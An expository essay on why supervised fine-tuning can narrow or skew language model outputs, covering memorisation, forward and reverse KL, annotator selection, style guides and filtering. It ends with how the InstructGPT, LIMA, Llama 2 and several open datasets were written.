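TV is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Since *k* lies between 0 and 1, its averages under the two distributions can't differ by more than the TV. By Pinsker's inequality, the TV is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The two responses in a pair are independent, so the KL divergence for pairs is twice that for single responses, and the factors of 2 and ½ cancel.

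The bound applies to each fitted model, not just to the average over runs, however the developer trained it. A model whose expected loss is close to the lowest possible therefore cannot be badly collapsed or badly over-dispersed. Because the bound depends on the square root of the divergence, halving the largest possible gap requires a divergence four times smaller.

Developers can't easily check whether they meet the condition. The loss on held-out references estimates the KL divergence plus the entropy of the dataset distribution, and nobody knows that entropy for real prompts with one response each. A held-out loss of 1.2 nats could come from a perfect model of varied answers or a poor model of answers that vary little.

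The bound is loose for long responses because, at a given average divergence per token, it grows with the square root of the response's length. For 300-token responses, it is informative only if the average divergence is below about 0.0033 nats per token, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires an average below about 0.00003. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the bound gives no useful number for their tests on computer programs, which can be hundreds of tokens long.

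Even a small absolute gap can be large relative to the target. If annotators had 1,000 equally likely responses to a prompt, their collision probability would be 0.001. The bound allows a model within 0.01 nats of the optimum to have a collision probability of 0.101, 101 times the target's. Skobelev and colleagues also derive a sharper bound for single tokens, based on the squared differences between probabilities. Across 150,000 contexts in their artificial language, the measured error was typically 14% of that bound and at most 98%.

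### What repeated passes do

An isolated prompt has no similar prompts to offset its one reference, so every pass pushes the model toward that same reference. The table shows what happens to the three openings when the only reference opens with A and each pass makes one update of step size 1. Entropy and losses are in nats.

| Updates | Probabilities of A / B / C | Entropy | Loss on the reference | Expected loss on new references |
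|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.74 / 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.90 / 0.07 / 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.94 / 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.42 |

As the loss on the reference and the entropy fall, the loss on new references rises, because four annotators in ten would open with B or C. This rise is the usual sign of memorisation, which *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) examines in models trained repeatedly on sequences from an artificial source of known entropy. In every run, the training loss fell far below that entropy, which no model can achieve on new sequences from the source.

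The same pattern appears in instruction tuning. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples from a cleaned version of the Alpaca instruction dataset. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on test responses fell from 4.67 to 2.90 after one pass, then rose to 3.23 after three and 21.88 after ten. After ten passes, the model predicted those responses much worse than it had before fine-tuning.

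Ruan and colleagues also measured the variety of outputs after three and ten passes of fine-tuning on maths solutions, using three model families and two ways of fine-tuning each. Embedding-based diversity was lower after ten passes in all six comparisons. For the Llama model fine-tuned with a small set of added weights, it fell from 9.08 to 6.57. A set of several solutions sampled from the ten-pass model was also less likely to include a correct one, although the model's accuracy with one attempt was about the same. Raising the sampling temperature as high as 2 didn't close the gap when a separate scoring model picked the best of many solutions.

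The argument so far covers prompts the model has memorised, but users mostly send new ones. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide evidence in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* that the low entropy carries over to new text. They trained models for 20 passes on 2,000 short passages of fiction, until the training loss was near zero, then tested them on 300 other texts, a third from the same fiction collection and the rest from Wikipedia and BBC News. On these texts, the average next-token entropy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 3.47 to 1.46, and its perplexity rose from 13 to 103. After "Manchester" in one of them, the model gave "United" a probability of 93%, although neither word appeared in the 2,000 passages. The model had apparently learned to be confident in general, as well as memorising particular text.

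Carlsson and colleagues also found that training on the same passages in a different order often changed which next token the model ranked as most likely. The variance term describes this case, where each model is confident in its prediction but the predictions differ between runs.

Their models' greedy outputs were nevertheless less repetitive than before. The share of distinct tokens in the Llama model's longer continuations rose from 34.5% to 62.6%, and human raters preferred the new text. The drop in repetition is consistent with the loss of diversity because it concerns variety within one response, and greedy decoding still returns the same response each time.

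Memorisation can change which token is most likely, whereas lowering the temperature never does. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 2,000 samples for 260 passes, then lowered the original model's temperature to about 0.59 so that both had the same entropy. The two models had the same most likely token only 57% of the time. In the three-opening example, a low temperature would always favour A, the most common opening, but memorisation favours whichever opening the developer recorded, which is B or C in 40% of runs.

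A developer who relied on held-out loss would stop training early, but other goals can justify more passes. In the Alpaca experiment, a judge model's preference for the fine-tuned model's answers rose until at least the third pass, after held-out loss had started to increase. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit on difficult maths and science questions. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained for 128 passes over 400 worked solutions scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher than one trained for a single pass over 51,200. As the number of passes increased, held-out loss rose and entropy fell, but accuracy improved.

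Part of the benefit came from learning to finish answers within the length limit. Models trained for one pass finished only 24% of their answers, against about 89% after 32 passes. The chance of solving a problem in at least one of several attempts also rose, unlike in the experiments by Ruan and colleagues. Low token entropy therefore doesn't always make repeated attempts less useful, especially if the alternative is a model that often fails to reach an answer.

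Published recipes vary widely in how many passes they make over the training data. Kopiczko and colleagues list two passes for Olmo 3, two or three for DeepSeek-R1, and 15 for LIMO, a reasoning model trained on a small curated set. Ruan and colleagues recommend one to four. They also found that models memorise sooner at higher learning rates, so the number of passes alone doesn't determine how much a model memorises.

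### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

Even with unlimited data, a model may be unable to match its target exactly. The choice of loss then decides which kind of error it makes. The SFT loss minimises KL(*d* ‖ *p*), known as the forward KL divergence, which averages over responses from the data. The reverse KL divergence, KL(*p* ‖ *d*), averages over the model's own responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,d) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{d(y)}$$

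Suppose annotators give each of two replies 48% of the time and each of two others 2% of the time, so the target distribution is (0.48, 0.48, 0.02, 0.02). Suppose also that the model can produce only two distributions, one uniform and one peaked on the first reply.

| Model's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Collision probability (target: 0.46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
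| Peaked: 0.97 / 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.55 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

For the uniform model, the forward KL is 0.96 × log(0.48/0.25) + 0.04 × log(0.02/0.25), or about 0.53. For the peaked model, the second reply alone contributes 0.48 × log(0.48/0.01), or 1.86, because the model almost never gives a reply that nearly half the annotators write. Cross-entropy training therefore favours the uniform model, which is over-dispersed. The reverse KL favours the peaked model. It hardly penalises that model for giving the second reply too little probability, because it weights each reply by the model's own probability, here only 0.01. It heavily penalises the uniform model for putting half its probability on replies that annotators rarely write.

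*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) turns the penalty for neglect into a general lower bound. If some group of responses has a total probability of *a* in the data and *b* under the model, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,p) \ge a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

For the second reply, with *a* = 0.48 and *b* = 0.01, the bound accounts for 1.52 of the peaked model's 1.55 nats. It grows without limit as *b* approaches zero.

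Researchers broadly agree on this contrast. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes SFT as mode-covering, and *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) warns that forward KL can make a small student model's outputs too diffuse. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) says that forward KL puts no penalty on responses outside the data, which is true only of the individual terms in the sum. Because probabilities must add up to one, any probability the model gives to those responses leaves less for the ones annotators wrote.

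A mode-covering loss trains the model to cover the target's common responses, not the base model's. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that forward KL can pull probability away from old responses to cover new ones, although one might expect it to preserve the model's old behaviour. The forgetting that Klypa and Cherednichenko describe is therefore compatible with a mode-covering loss.

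Memorisation is consistent with covering the training data, because the data contains only one response to an isolated prompt and a model that always gives that response has covered everything. When a model can match its target exactly, the direction of the KL divergence makes no difference, since both directions are zero at the same distribution. Where limited capacity prevents an exact match, cross-entropy should tend to make outputs too varied, but it is unclear how often capacity is the limiting factor in practice.

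### Other causes of mode-seeking behaviour

If a model settles on one of several common responses after SFT, the direction of the KL divergence is thus not a good explanation. There are four main candidates, and more than one may apply to the same model:

- Memorisation of single references, especially after many passes over a small dataset.
- Narrow data, which a model can copy accurately and still seem collapsed in comparison with the population.
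- Decoding at a low temperature, which sharpens the output of even a perfectly fitted model.
- Later training, such as preference training, which has a different objective.

Decoding settings can have a large effect on output entropy. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, DeepSeek reports the same settings that Karouzos and colleagues used, a temperature of 0.6 and a cut-off at 95% of the probability. If a model had learned the 60/30/10 split perfectly, the lower temperature would change it to about 73%, 23% and 4%. A and B together would then exceed 95%, so the cut-off would remove C, the opening that one annotator in ten uses, and leave A at 76% and B at 24%. The collision probability would rise from 0.46 to 0.64. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs default to a temperature of 1, but the companies don't disclose the settings of their chat products.

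Later training can change the optimum itself. A common form of preference training maximises a reward *r* while penalising distance from a reference model, usually the SFT model. At the optimum, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and opening with A earns one more point than the other openings, a 60/30/10 model moves to about 80%, 15% and 5%, and its collision probability rises to 0.67. More data wouldn't reverse this, because the new distribution is the optimum of the new objective.

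*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* shows that this objective is equivalent to minimising a reverse KL divergence, so mode-seeking can occur here when the model can't match the ideal result. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes towards collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this. But with the penalty, how varied the outputs become depends on the reward. If C got the extra point instead, the split would be about 51%, 26% and 23%, which is more varied than what the annotators wrote.

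## Theory: how style guides, annotator selection and filtering change the target

A model that fits its training data perfectly learns the dataset distribution, and developers shape that distribution when they hire annotators, tell them how to write and decide which responses to keep.

### The dataset as a filtered mixture of annotators

Call a response a draft until it passes review. Annotator *a* writes a share *w*ₐ of all drafts, and the shares add up to one. After reading style guide *g*, this annotator answers prompt *x* with *y* with probability *p*ₐ(*y* | *x*, *g*), and reviewers accept that draft with probability *r*(*x*, *y*). The dataset distribution is then

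$$d(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)\,\sum_a w_a\, p_a(y \mid x, g)}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the share of drafts for the prompt that pass. For a population of *M* people who answer freely, the population distribution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{a=1}^{M} p_a(y \mid x)$$

The table compares the two formulas term by term.

| Step | Population | Dataset | Condition for an unbiased sample that can fail |
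|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and workload | $1/M$ for each person | $w_a$, which is zero for anyone the developer doesn't hire | Everyone is equally likely to write the reference |
| Instructions | $p_a(y \mid x)$ | $p_a(y \mid x, g)$ | Annotators write as they see fit |
| Review | No filter | $r(x,y)$ | The chance of keeping a response doesn't depend on its content |

Filtering can change the mix of annotators as well as the kinds of response, because annotators whose drafts usually pass write a larger share of the dataset than of the drafts. If the developer drops a prompt whenever its draft fails, prompts with a low *Z* also become rarer.

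There is good evidence that individual annotators differ, at least when they label text. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to predict each annotator's own labels on tasks such as judging humour and detecting hate speech. Giving the classifiers learned representations of the annotators and their labelling habits improved performance by 4% to 17% on four datasets with more than 50 annotators each.

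### A filter that favours lists

Suppose annotators answer a kind of prompt with a plain paragraph half the time, a list 30% of the time and an anecdote 20% of the time. Reviewers like lists and dislike anecdotes.

| | Plain paragraph | List | Anecdote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Acceptance rate | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Share × rate | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Share of the dataset | 45% | 48% | 7% |

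The products add up to 0.56, the share of drafts that pass the filter, and dividing each product by this total gives the last row. Lists replace paragraphs as the most common form, and entropy falls from about 1.03 to 0.90 nats. A model that reproduces this dataset's distribution perfectly will be less varied than the annotators because of the filtering, not the loss.

A filter can also increase variety. If it accepted the three forms at rates of 0.4, 0.67 and 1, they would be equally common in the dataset, and entropy would rise to 1.10.

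Preference training reweights responses in the same way as filtering. Accepting 90% of lists and 20% of anecdotes has the same effect as giving lists 1.5 more points of reward than anecdotes when the penalty strength β is 1. A developer who filters demonstrations in effect applies a reward before preference training begins.

### Why more data doesn't repair the skew

As the dataset grows, the share of lists in it approaches 48% rather than the population's 30%. The table compares this 18-point selection error with the sampling error, the typical random variation around 48%.

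| References | Sampling error (standard error) | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 18 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 18 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 18 points |

An estimate of how often the population writes lists would have a lower average squared error from seven unfiltered responses chosen at random than from a million filtered ones.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error when only some members of a population end up in the data:

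$$\text{recorded average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here *f* is the recorded share of the population, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and whether a member is recorded. In the list example, the population is the drafts, and the quantity is 1 for a list and 0 for anything else. Then ρ is 0.45, *f* is 0.56 and σ is 0.46, which gives the 18 points. Ordering twice as many drafts from the same annotators and reviewers doubles both the recorded responses and the total, so neither *f* nor the error changes.

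A much weaker correlation can still cause large errors when the recorded share is small. Meng estimates a ρ of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey before the 2016 US election. With that correlation, 2.3 million responses, about 1% of eligible voters, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that two very large surveys overestimated state vaccination rates by 16 and 9 percentage points in March 2021. The survey with the larger error had very narrow confidence intervals because the usual formulas account only for sampling error.

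Held-out loss can't reveal the skew either if the held-out references passed the same review. On those references, a model that matches the filtered data would have an average loss of 0.90 nats, compared with 1.00 for a model that matches the population, so choosing the model with the lower loss would mean choosing the one that is wrong about the population.

A developer who knows how often reviewers accept each kind of response can undo the filter by weighting each reference by one over the acceptance rate for its kind. Counting each paragraph twice, each list 1.1 times and each anecdote five times restores the 50/30/20 split. But no weighting can restore a kind of response that reviewers always reject.

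Survey researchers use similar weights for people. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, weight annotators by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the annotator pool. They simulated a population where half the people were more likely to call a tweet offensive. When the less sensitive half supplied too many of the labels, the classifier's probabilities became less accurate but its yes-or-no decisions hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the decisions could miss the skew.

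Duplicating labels from the under-represented group corrected the probabilities for offensive language, but the results for hate speech, which was rarer in the data, were less clear. Eckman and colleagues also warn that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used for the weights are related to how people annotate.

### When one annotator writes half the data

Suppose ten people write a dataset, and one of them writes half of it while the other nine share the rest equally. The effective number of annotators, calculated like the effective number of responses, is

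$$\frac{1}{\sum_a w_a^2} = \frac{1}{0.5^2 + 9 \times (1/18)^2} = \frac{1}{0.278} \approx 3.6$$

The sum in the denominator is also the chance that two randomly chosen references have the same author.

Suppose that 30% of the population always answers in lists and everyone else never does. If the developer hires the ten annotators at random, the variance of the share of lists in the dataset is 0.3 × 0.7 divided by the effective number of annotators. The standard error is about 14 points if all ten write the same number of responses, but 24 points if one of them writes half the responses. If 10,000 people wrote one response each, the standard error would be about half a point.

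This error averages to zero over many possible hirings, whereas the filter always favours lists. Hiring more people would reduce the error, but collecting more responses from the same ten wouldn't.

The errors are also correlated across prompts, because a prolific annotator brings the same habits to recipes, tax questions and poems. The prompt usually gives no hint of who wrote the reference, so the model can't tie those habits to particular requests. If the person who wrote half the data always starts by praising the question, the model fits the data best by doing so in about half its responses, whatever the topic. With many annotators, one person's odd opening to a recipe request has little influence, because other people open their replies to similar requests differently.

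Concentration of this kind was common in older datasets. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three datasets of sentences and questions written by paid workers. One worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Five of the 132 contributors to CommonsenseQA wrote about 70% of its examples, so the effective number of writers was at most about ten.

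Models could pick up on these writers' habits. A classifier identified OpenBookQA's most prolific author from the text alone with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. When Geva and colleagues tested question-answering models on OpenBookQA questions by people who had written none of the training data, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. For the most prolific authors in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, adding a small number of their questions to the training data raised accuracy on their other questions by 10 to 20 points, so those questions weren't simply harder. The effect was marginal in the third dataset, which was much larger and less dominated by a few writers.

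### Four ways to obtain a reference

The same prompt can have very different reference distributions depending on how the developer collects responses. The table uses the earlier example of paragraphs, lists and anecdotes. The figures for the style guide and the selected pool are invented. The last row shows the distribution if a reviewer sees four drafts by random annotators and always prefers lists to paragraphs and paragraphs to anecdotes.

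| Source of the reference | Paragraph / list / anecdote | Entropy (nats) | How to recover the population's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random annotator, no guide | 50% / 30% / 20% | 1.03 | Nothing to correct |
| Random annotator, with a guide that recommends lists | 20% / 70% / 10% | 0.80 | Collect new responses without the guide |
| Pool of technical writers, no guide | 30% / 60% / 10% | 0.90 | Hire more widely, or reweight if the pool includes every kind of writer |
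| Best of four drafts | 24% / 76% / 0.2% | 0.56 | Keep one of the four at random |

A randomly chosen annotator who follows a style guide provides an unbiased sample of what the population would write under that guide. Responses from a selected pool of annotators may be unrepresentative of the population even when they write without a guide.

When the reviewer chooses the best draft, the skew grows with the number of drafts, unlike with a pass-or-fail filter. The reviewer picks a paragraph or an anecdote only if none of the drafts is a list, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%, with four drafts and 0.3% with sixteen. Amin and colleagues prove more generally that if one kind of response dominates the highest rewards, the average training gradient approaches the gradient for that kind alone as the pool of candidates grows. In their experiments, models trained on the highest-reward responses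 also had the least varied outputs.

### How a guide changes the centre and the spread

A style guide can change the typical response, the variety of responses or both. For example, one guide might change the length of responses by asking annotators to add a 100-word worked example, and another by asking them to aim for 200 words.

| | 100 words | 200 words | 300 words | 400 words | Mean | Entropy (nats) |
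|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 200 | 1.04 |
| "Add a worked example" | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 300 | 1.04 |
| "Aim for 200 words" | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% | 200 | 0.39 |

Asking for a worked example makes the average response 100 words longer without changing the spread. The word target removes most of the spread but leaves the average the same. Diversity measures detect only the loss of spread. A model trained under the worked-example guide would have the same collision probability as the population, so the ratio would be exactly 1 even though its responses would be 100 words too long on average.

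Task design can unintentionally move the centre. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a labelling task with the same tweets and definitions. The versions differed only in the order of the questions and how they were split across screens. Annotators labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when the questions about hate speech and offensive language were on one screen, but 33.5% when they judged every tweet for hate speech before judging any for offensive language.

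Detailed instructions can greatly reduce how much annotators' answers vary. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Average agreement, an estimate of the labels' collision probability, was 74% in the group giving their personal opinion, 73% in the group given only a short definition, and 94% in the group given detailed guidelines. A vague style guide may therefore leave most of that variation unchanged.

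### Is a skewed target a fault?

Developers often write a style guide because they want a model that gives accurate, clear responses in a consistent tone, rather than one that answers as its annotators would if left to themselves. By that standard, responses written without the guide would be the skewed sample.

The same filter can look harmful or helpful depending on the target. Relative to the population's 50/30/20 split, the filter that favours lists shifts 18 points of probability to the wrong form. But if the developer wants 20% paragraphs, 70% lists and 10% anecdotes, the unfiltered drafts have 40 points in the wrong place and the filtered dataset has only 25. Meng makes the same point about data in general, that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another.

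Röttger and colleagues defend deliberately skewing labelled data. They argue that a researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs annotators to disagree freely, while an engineer moderating a social media site needs labels that follow the company's policy. They consider neither approach inherently better, but criticise datasets that follow neither. They also point out that written guidelines let other people examine and dispute the chosen standard.

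Matching a population has drawbacks. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) note in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that a model that did this would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour must be tightly controlled. They also ask whose answers a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match, since for many open-ended questions there is no data on how often people give each response. A model could instead represent disagreement while giving the same response every time, if that response described the range of reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism.

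More recent work also treats the target as something developers have to state. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that anyone who claims that a model represents people's preferences must specify what the model should do with disagreement and whose preferences count. They add that a model whose responses vary little may be correct if the people it represents mostly agree. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to remove annotator bias from preference training, acknowledges that preference data alone can't determine which features of a response are bias and which are quality. Developers have to decide that, preferably with the people affected.

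The defence is convincing for features that developers chose, but style guides and filters also change features that nobody considered. Suppose 60% of lists, 20% of paragraphs and 10% of anecdotes end with an offer of further help, which makes 30% of all drafts. If filtering increases the proportion of lists, that share could rise to 39% of the dataset, even though no reviewer considered closing lines. Annotators can also copy incidental wording from the examples in their instructions, as Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) found in *Don't Blame the Annotator*. Where a guide gives no instruction, annotators use their own judgement, so a small team's habits shape the dataset.

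The defence is weaker still when the filter is a learned reward model, because it has no written rules for people to examine and developers may not know which features raise its scores.

The defence also fails when people use a model to represent a population, for example to simulate survey respondents. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested 100 combinations of an opinion question and a described persona, asking the model each one 50 times. For 57 of the combinations, the model gave the same answer every time. That may be fine for an assistant, but a survey needs to capture how much people with the same description disagree. The result doesn't show which stage of training is responsible for the repeated answers.

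Fine-tuning on a population's average answers may not help a model reproduce the groups within that population. Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, fine-tuned models on answers derived from aggregate survey results for Germany and Mexico. Training on the Mexican answers brought the models' average response closer to the Mexican average, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a combined score for how well they reproduced individual groups and the differences between them fell slightly, by 0.010. The references summarized many people's answers before training, so they contained little information about how those people differed.

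Even a perfect match to the overall distribution can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still gets the overall 50% right. Similarly, a fine-tuned model can reproduce the whole mixture while misrepresenting the annotators who make it up.

*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on small samples of individual people's answers made simulated survey answers more varied and closer to real answers for every ethnic group. But a more demographically diverse training sample didn't always improve the match for minority groups, and even with a balanced sample the models matched White participants best.

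## Dataset records: who wrote the demonstrations and under what instructions

Developers of several early assistants and open datasets described in detail how they obtained their demonstrations. They chose the writers rather than drawing them at random from a population, told them what a good answer looked like, and in most cases edited or discarded responses that didn't fit.

### InstructGPT: forty screened contractors

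*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average rating of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, so that the team would cover a wide range.

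Most of these criteria favour people who think like the researchers, but it isn't clear that the screening produced a uniform team. The contractors who passed agreed with one another on rankings about 73% of the time, while a separate group hired from the same vendors without screening agreed 77% of the time. These figures only measure agreement in judging responses, and people who agree on which answer is better may still write very different ones.

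Ouyang and colleagues say that the group doesn't represent the people who use the models. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers kept the group small so they could communicate closely with it. Even 40 people hired at random and writing equal shares would have been a small sample. If 30% of the population always answered in lists, the share of lists in that sample's data would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

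The dataset had 14,378 prompts, including those held out for validation, with one demonstration each. Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts, and OpenAI's customers submitted the rest. There were fewer separate writing tasks than prompts, because the researchers built several training pairs from one instruction by varying the examples shown with it. Half of the demonstrations for contractor-written prompts had at most 18 tokens, which leaves little room for a personal style.

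Contractors had to infer what the user wanted, skip prompts that were very unclear, and put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The instructions changed during the project, and the researchers settled borderline cases in a shared chat room. The excerpt printed in the paper covers the rating of finished models' outputs, not the writing of demonstrations. For those ratings, OpenAI usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead.

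OpenAI trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes, although the validation loss showed overfitting after one. The researchers chose the final supervised model by its reward-model score, and extra passes improved both that score and human ratings. Extra passes can also make a model narrower than its data, so a lack of variety in InstructGPT may not come from its 40 contractors alone.

### LIMA: one style on purpose

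In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples to test the idea that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and that fine-tuning teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They therefore looked for varied prompts and stylistically uniform responses.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of the responses in "a uniform tone", and many begin by acknowledging the question before answering it. In the earlier example of three openings, this habit would shift the split towards A, the short acknowledgement, and away from replies that start with the answer or ask a question. They report that the consistent format generally improved performance in preliminary experiments, and they suspect that it helps the model reason before it answers.

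Most of the other responses came from websites, and the filters reshaped them:

- Stack Exchange supplied 400 answers. The researchers took the top-voted answer to each question, then dropped any that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person or dependent on other answers.
- wikiHow supplied 200 articles. The researchers replaced their usual opening, "This article...", with "The following answer...", so up to a fifth of the dataset could begin with the same three words.
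- Reddit supplied 150 pieces of creative writing, which the researchers picked by hand from highly upvoted posts.

The last 50 examples came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers edited some to match their own style. Taking the top-voted answer means picking the highest-rated of several, so the skew should grow with the number of answers a question received.

Zhou and colleagues tested the filters by training a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples with and without them. ChatGPT graded helpfulness on a six-point scale and scored the model trained on filtered data about half a point higher. The filters removed poor answers as well as unwanted styles, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from uniform style.

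They trained for 15 passes and chose a checkpoint by hand between the fifth and the tenth, because they had found that perplexity didn't track output quality. Like OpenAI, they didn't choose the checkpoint that best predicted new references.

### Llama 2: tests, editors and vendors

Meta vetted its annotators more formally, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Applicants took a timed test of grammar, comprehension and writing style, and needed 90% on the first part to continue. They had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of another set of questions, some about sensitive topics. They also had to agree with the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions about judging answers. Finally, they wrote responses to at least six prompts, and Meta staff graded those responses by hand.

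Annotators were instructed to be "informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless", and to put harmlessness first when these aims conflicted, the opposite of OpenAI's order during training. Content managers then reviewed the responses. They approved those that met the guidelines, rejected those that needed major changes, and could edit the rest for grammar, structure and style. An acceptance rate doesn't capture these edits, which bring responses closer to the content manager's own taste and can spread one person's habits across many annotators' work.

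In the examples Meta published, the annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer. A prompt may therefore contain clues to who wrote it, and a model could learn to associate each annotator's way of asking with that annotator's habits in answering. It would then combine responses from different annotators less well than if someone else had written the prompts.

Meta set aside millions of examples from outside datasets, found that a few thousand of its own gave better results, and stopped at 27,540, which it trained on for two passes. Annotations from different vendors led to "markedly different" model performance. But vendors can differ in whom they hire, how they train them and how they check their work all at once, so the finding doesn't identify the cause.

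*Llama 2* reports that even vetted, proficient annotators wrote "with significant variation" and that the fine-tuned model learned this variation, including the worst of it. This fits the view that training with this loss makes a model copy its data faithfully. But the evidence is a spread in reward-model scores, which reflects variation in quality, not in wording or meaning. Meta considered the spread a defect, and preference training later removed the low-scoring answers.

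### Volunteers, employees and skilled annotators

The writers for three open datasets from 2023 were recruited in quite different ways. For OpenAssistant, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages, including about 70,000 replies in the role of the assistant (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*).

A small group of very active users contributed a large share of the data, so the effective number of writers was much lower than the headcount. Of 270 people who answered a survey on the project's chat server, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data probably over-represents the values and interests of the most active contributors.

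Other volunteers reviewed each reply and ranked competing replies to the same message. Contributors earned points for highly ranked replies, which gave them a reason to write what their peers liked. Reviewers and moderators had deleted about 5% of the messages in a sample of 74,781.

Choosing among replies can have a larger effect. At the time of publication, the project's settings allowed up to two replies per message, and the researchers trained one model only on the top-ranked conversations. In the earlier example of paragraphs, lists and anecdotes, always keeping the better of two drafts would raise the share of lists from 30% to 51% and cut anecdotes from 20% to 4%.

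Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) reports that Databricks, a software company, asked its 5,000 employees to write training data for Dolly, an open alternative to ChatGPT. A contest encouraged them to take part, according to Search Engine Journal. Databricks says employees wrote the data in March and April 2023.

Thousands of Databricks employees wrote the dataset's more than 15,000 records, so the average contributor wrote only a few. Authorship was far less concentrated than in InstructGPT, unless the contest produced some very prolific entrants, but all the writers worked for one technology company. Databricks invited them to write in eight categories and gave examples of each. It barred them from using generative AI or any website except Wikipedia. Employees who answered colleagues' questions had to choose ones they could reasonably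 be expected to answer correctly. This probably made the answers more accurate, but it also meant that the people answering a given question weren't a random sample of staff.

Skilled annotators wrote the 10,000 instructions and demonstrations in *No Robots*, and Hugging Face advertises that no GPT model generated them. Annotators chosen for skill may write better than volunteers, but they are also less likely to give the plain, hurried or clumsy answers that a general population would.

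| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the responses | How developers shaped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 14,378 prompts | About 40 screened contractors | Written instructions and a shared chat room |
| LIMA | 1,000 examples | The researchers and website users | A uniform tone, votes and filters |
| Llama 2 | 27,540 annotations | Vendors' annotators who passed four tests | Guidelines, editing and approval |
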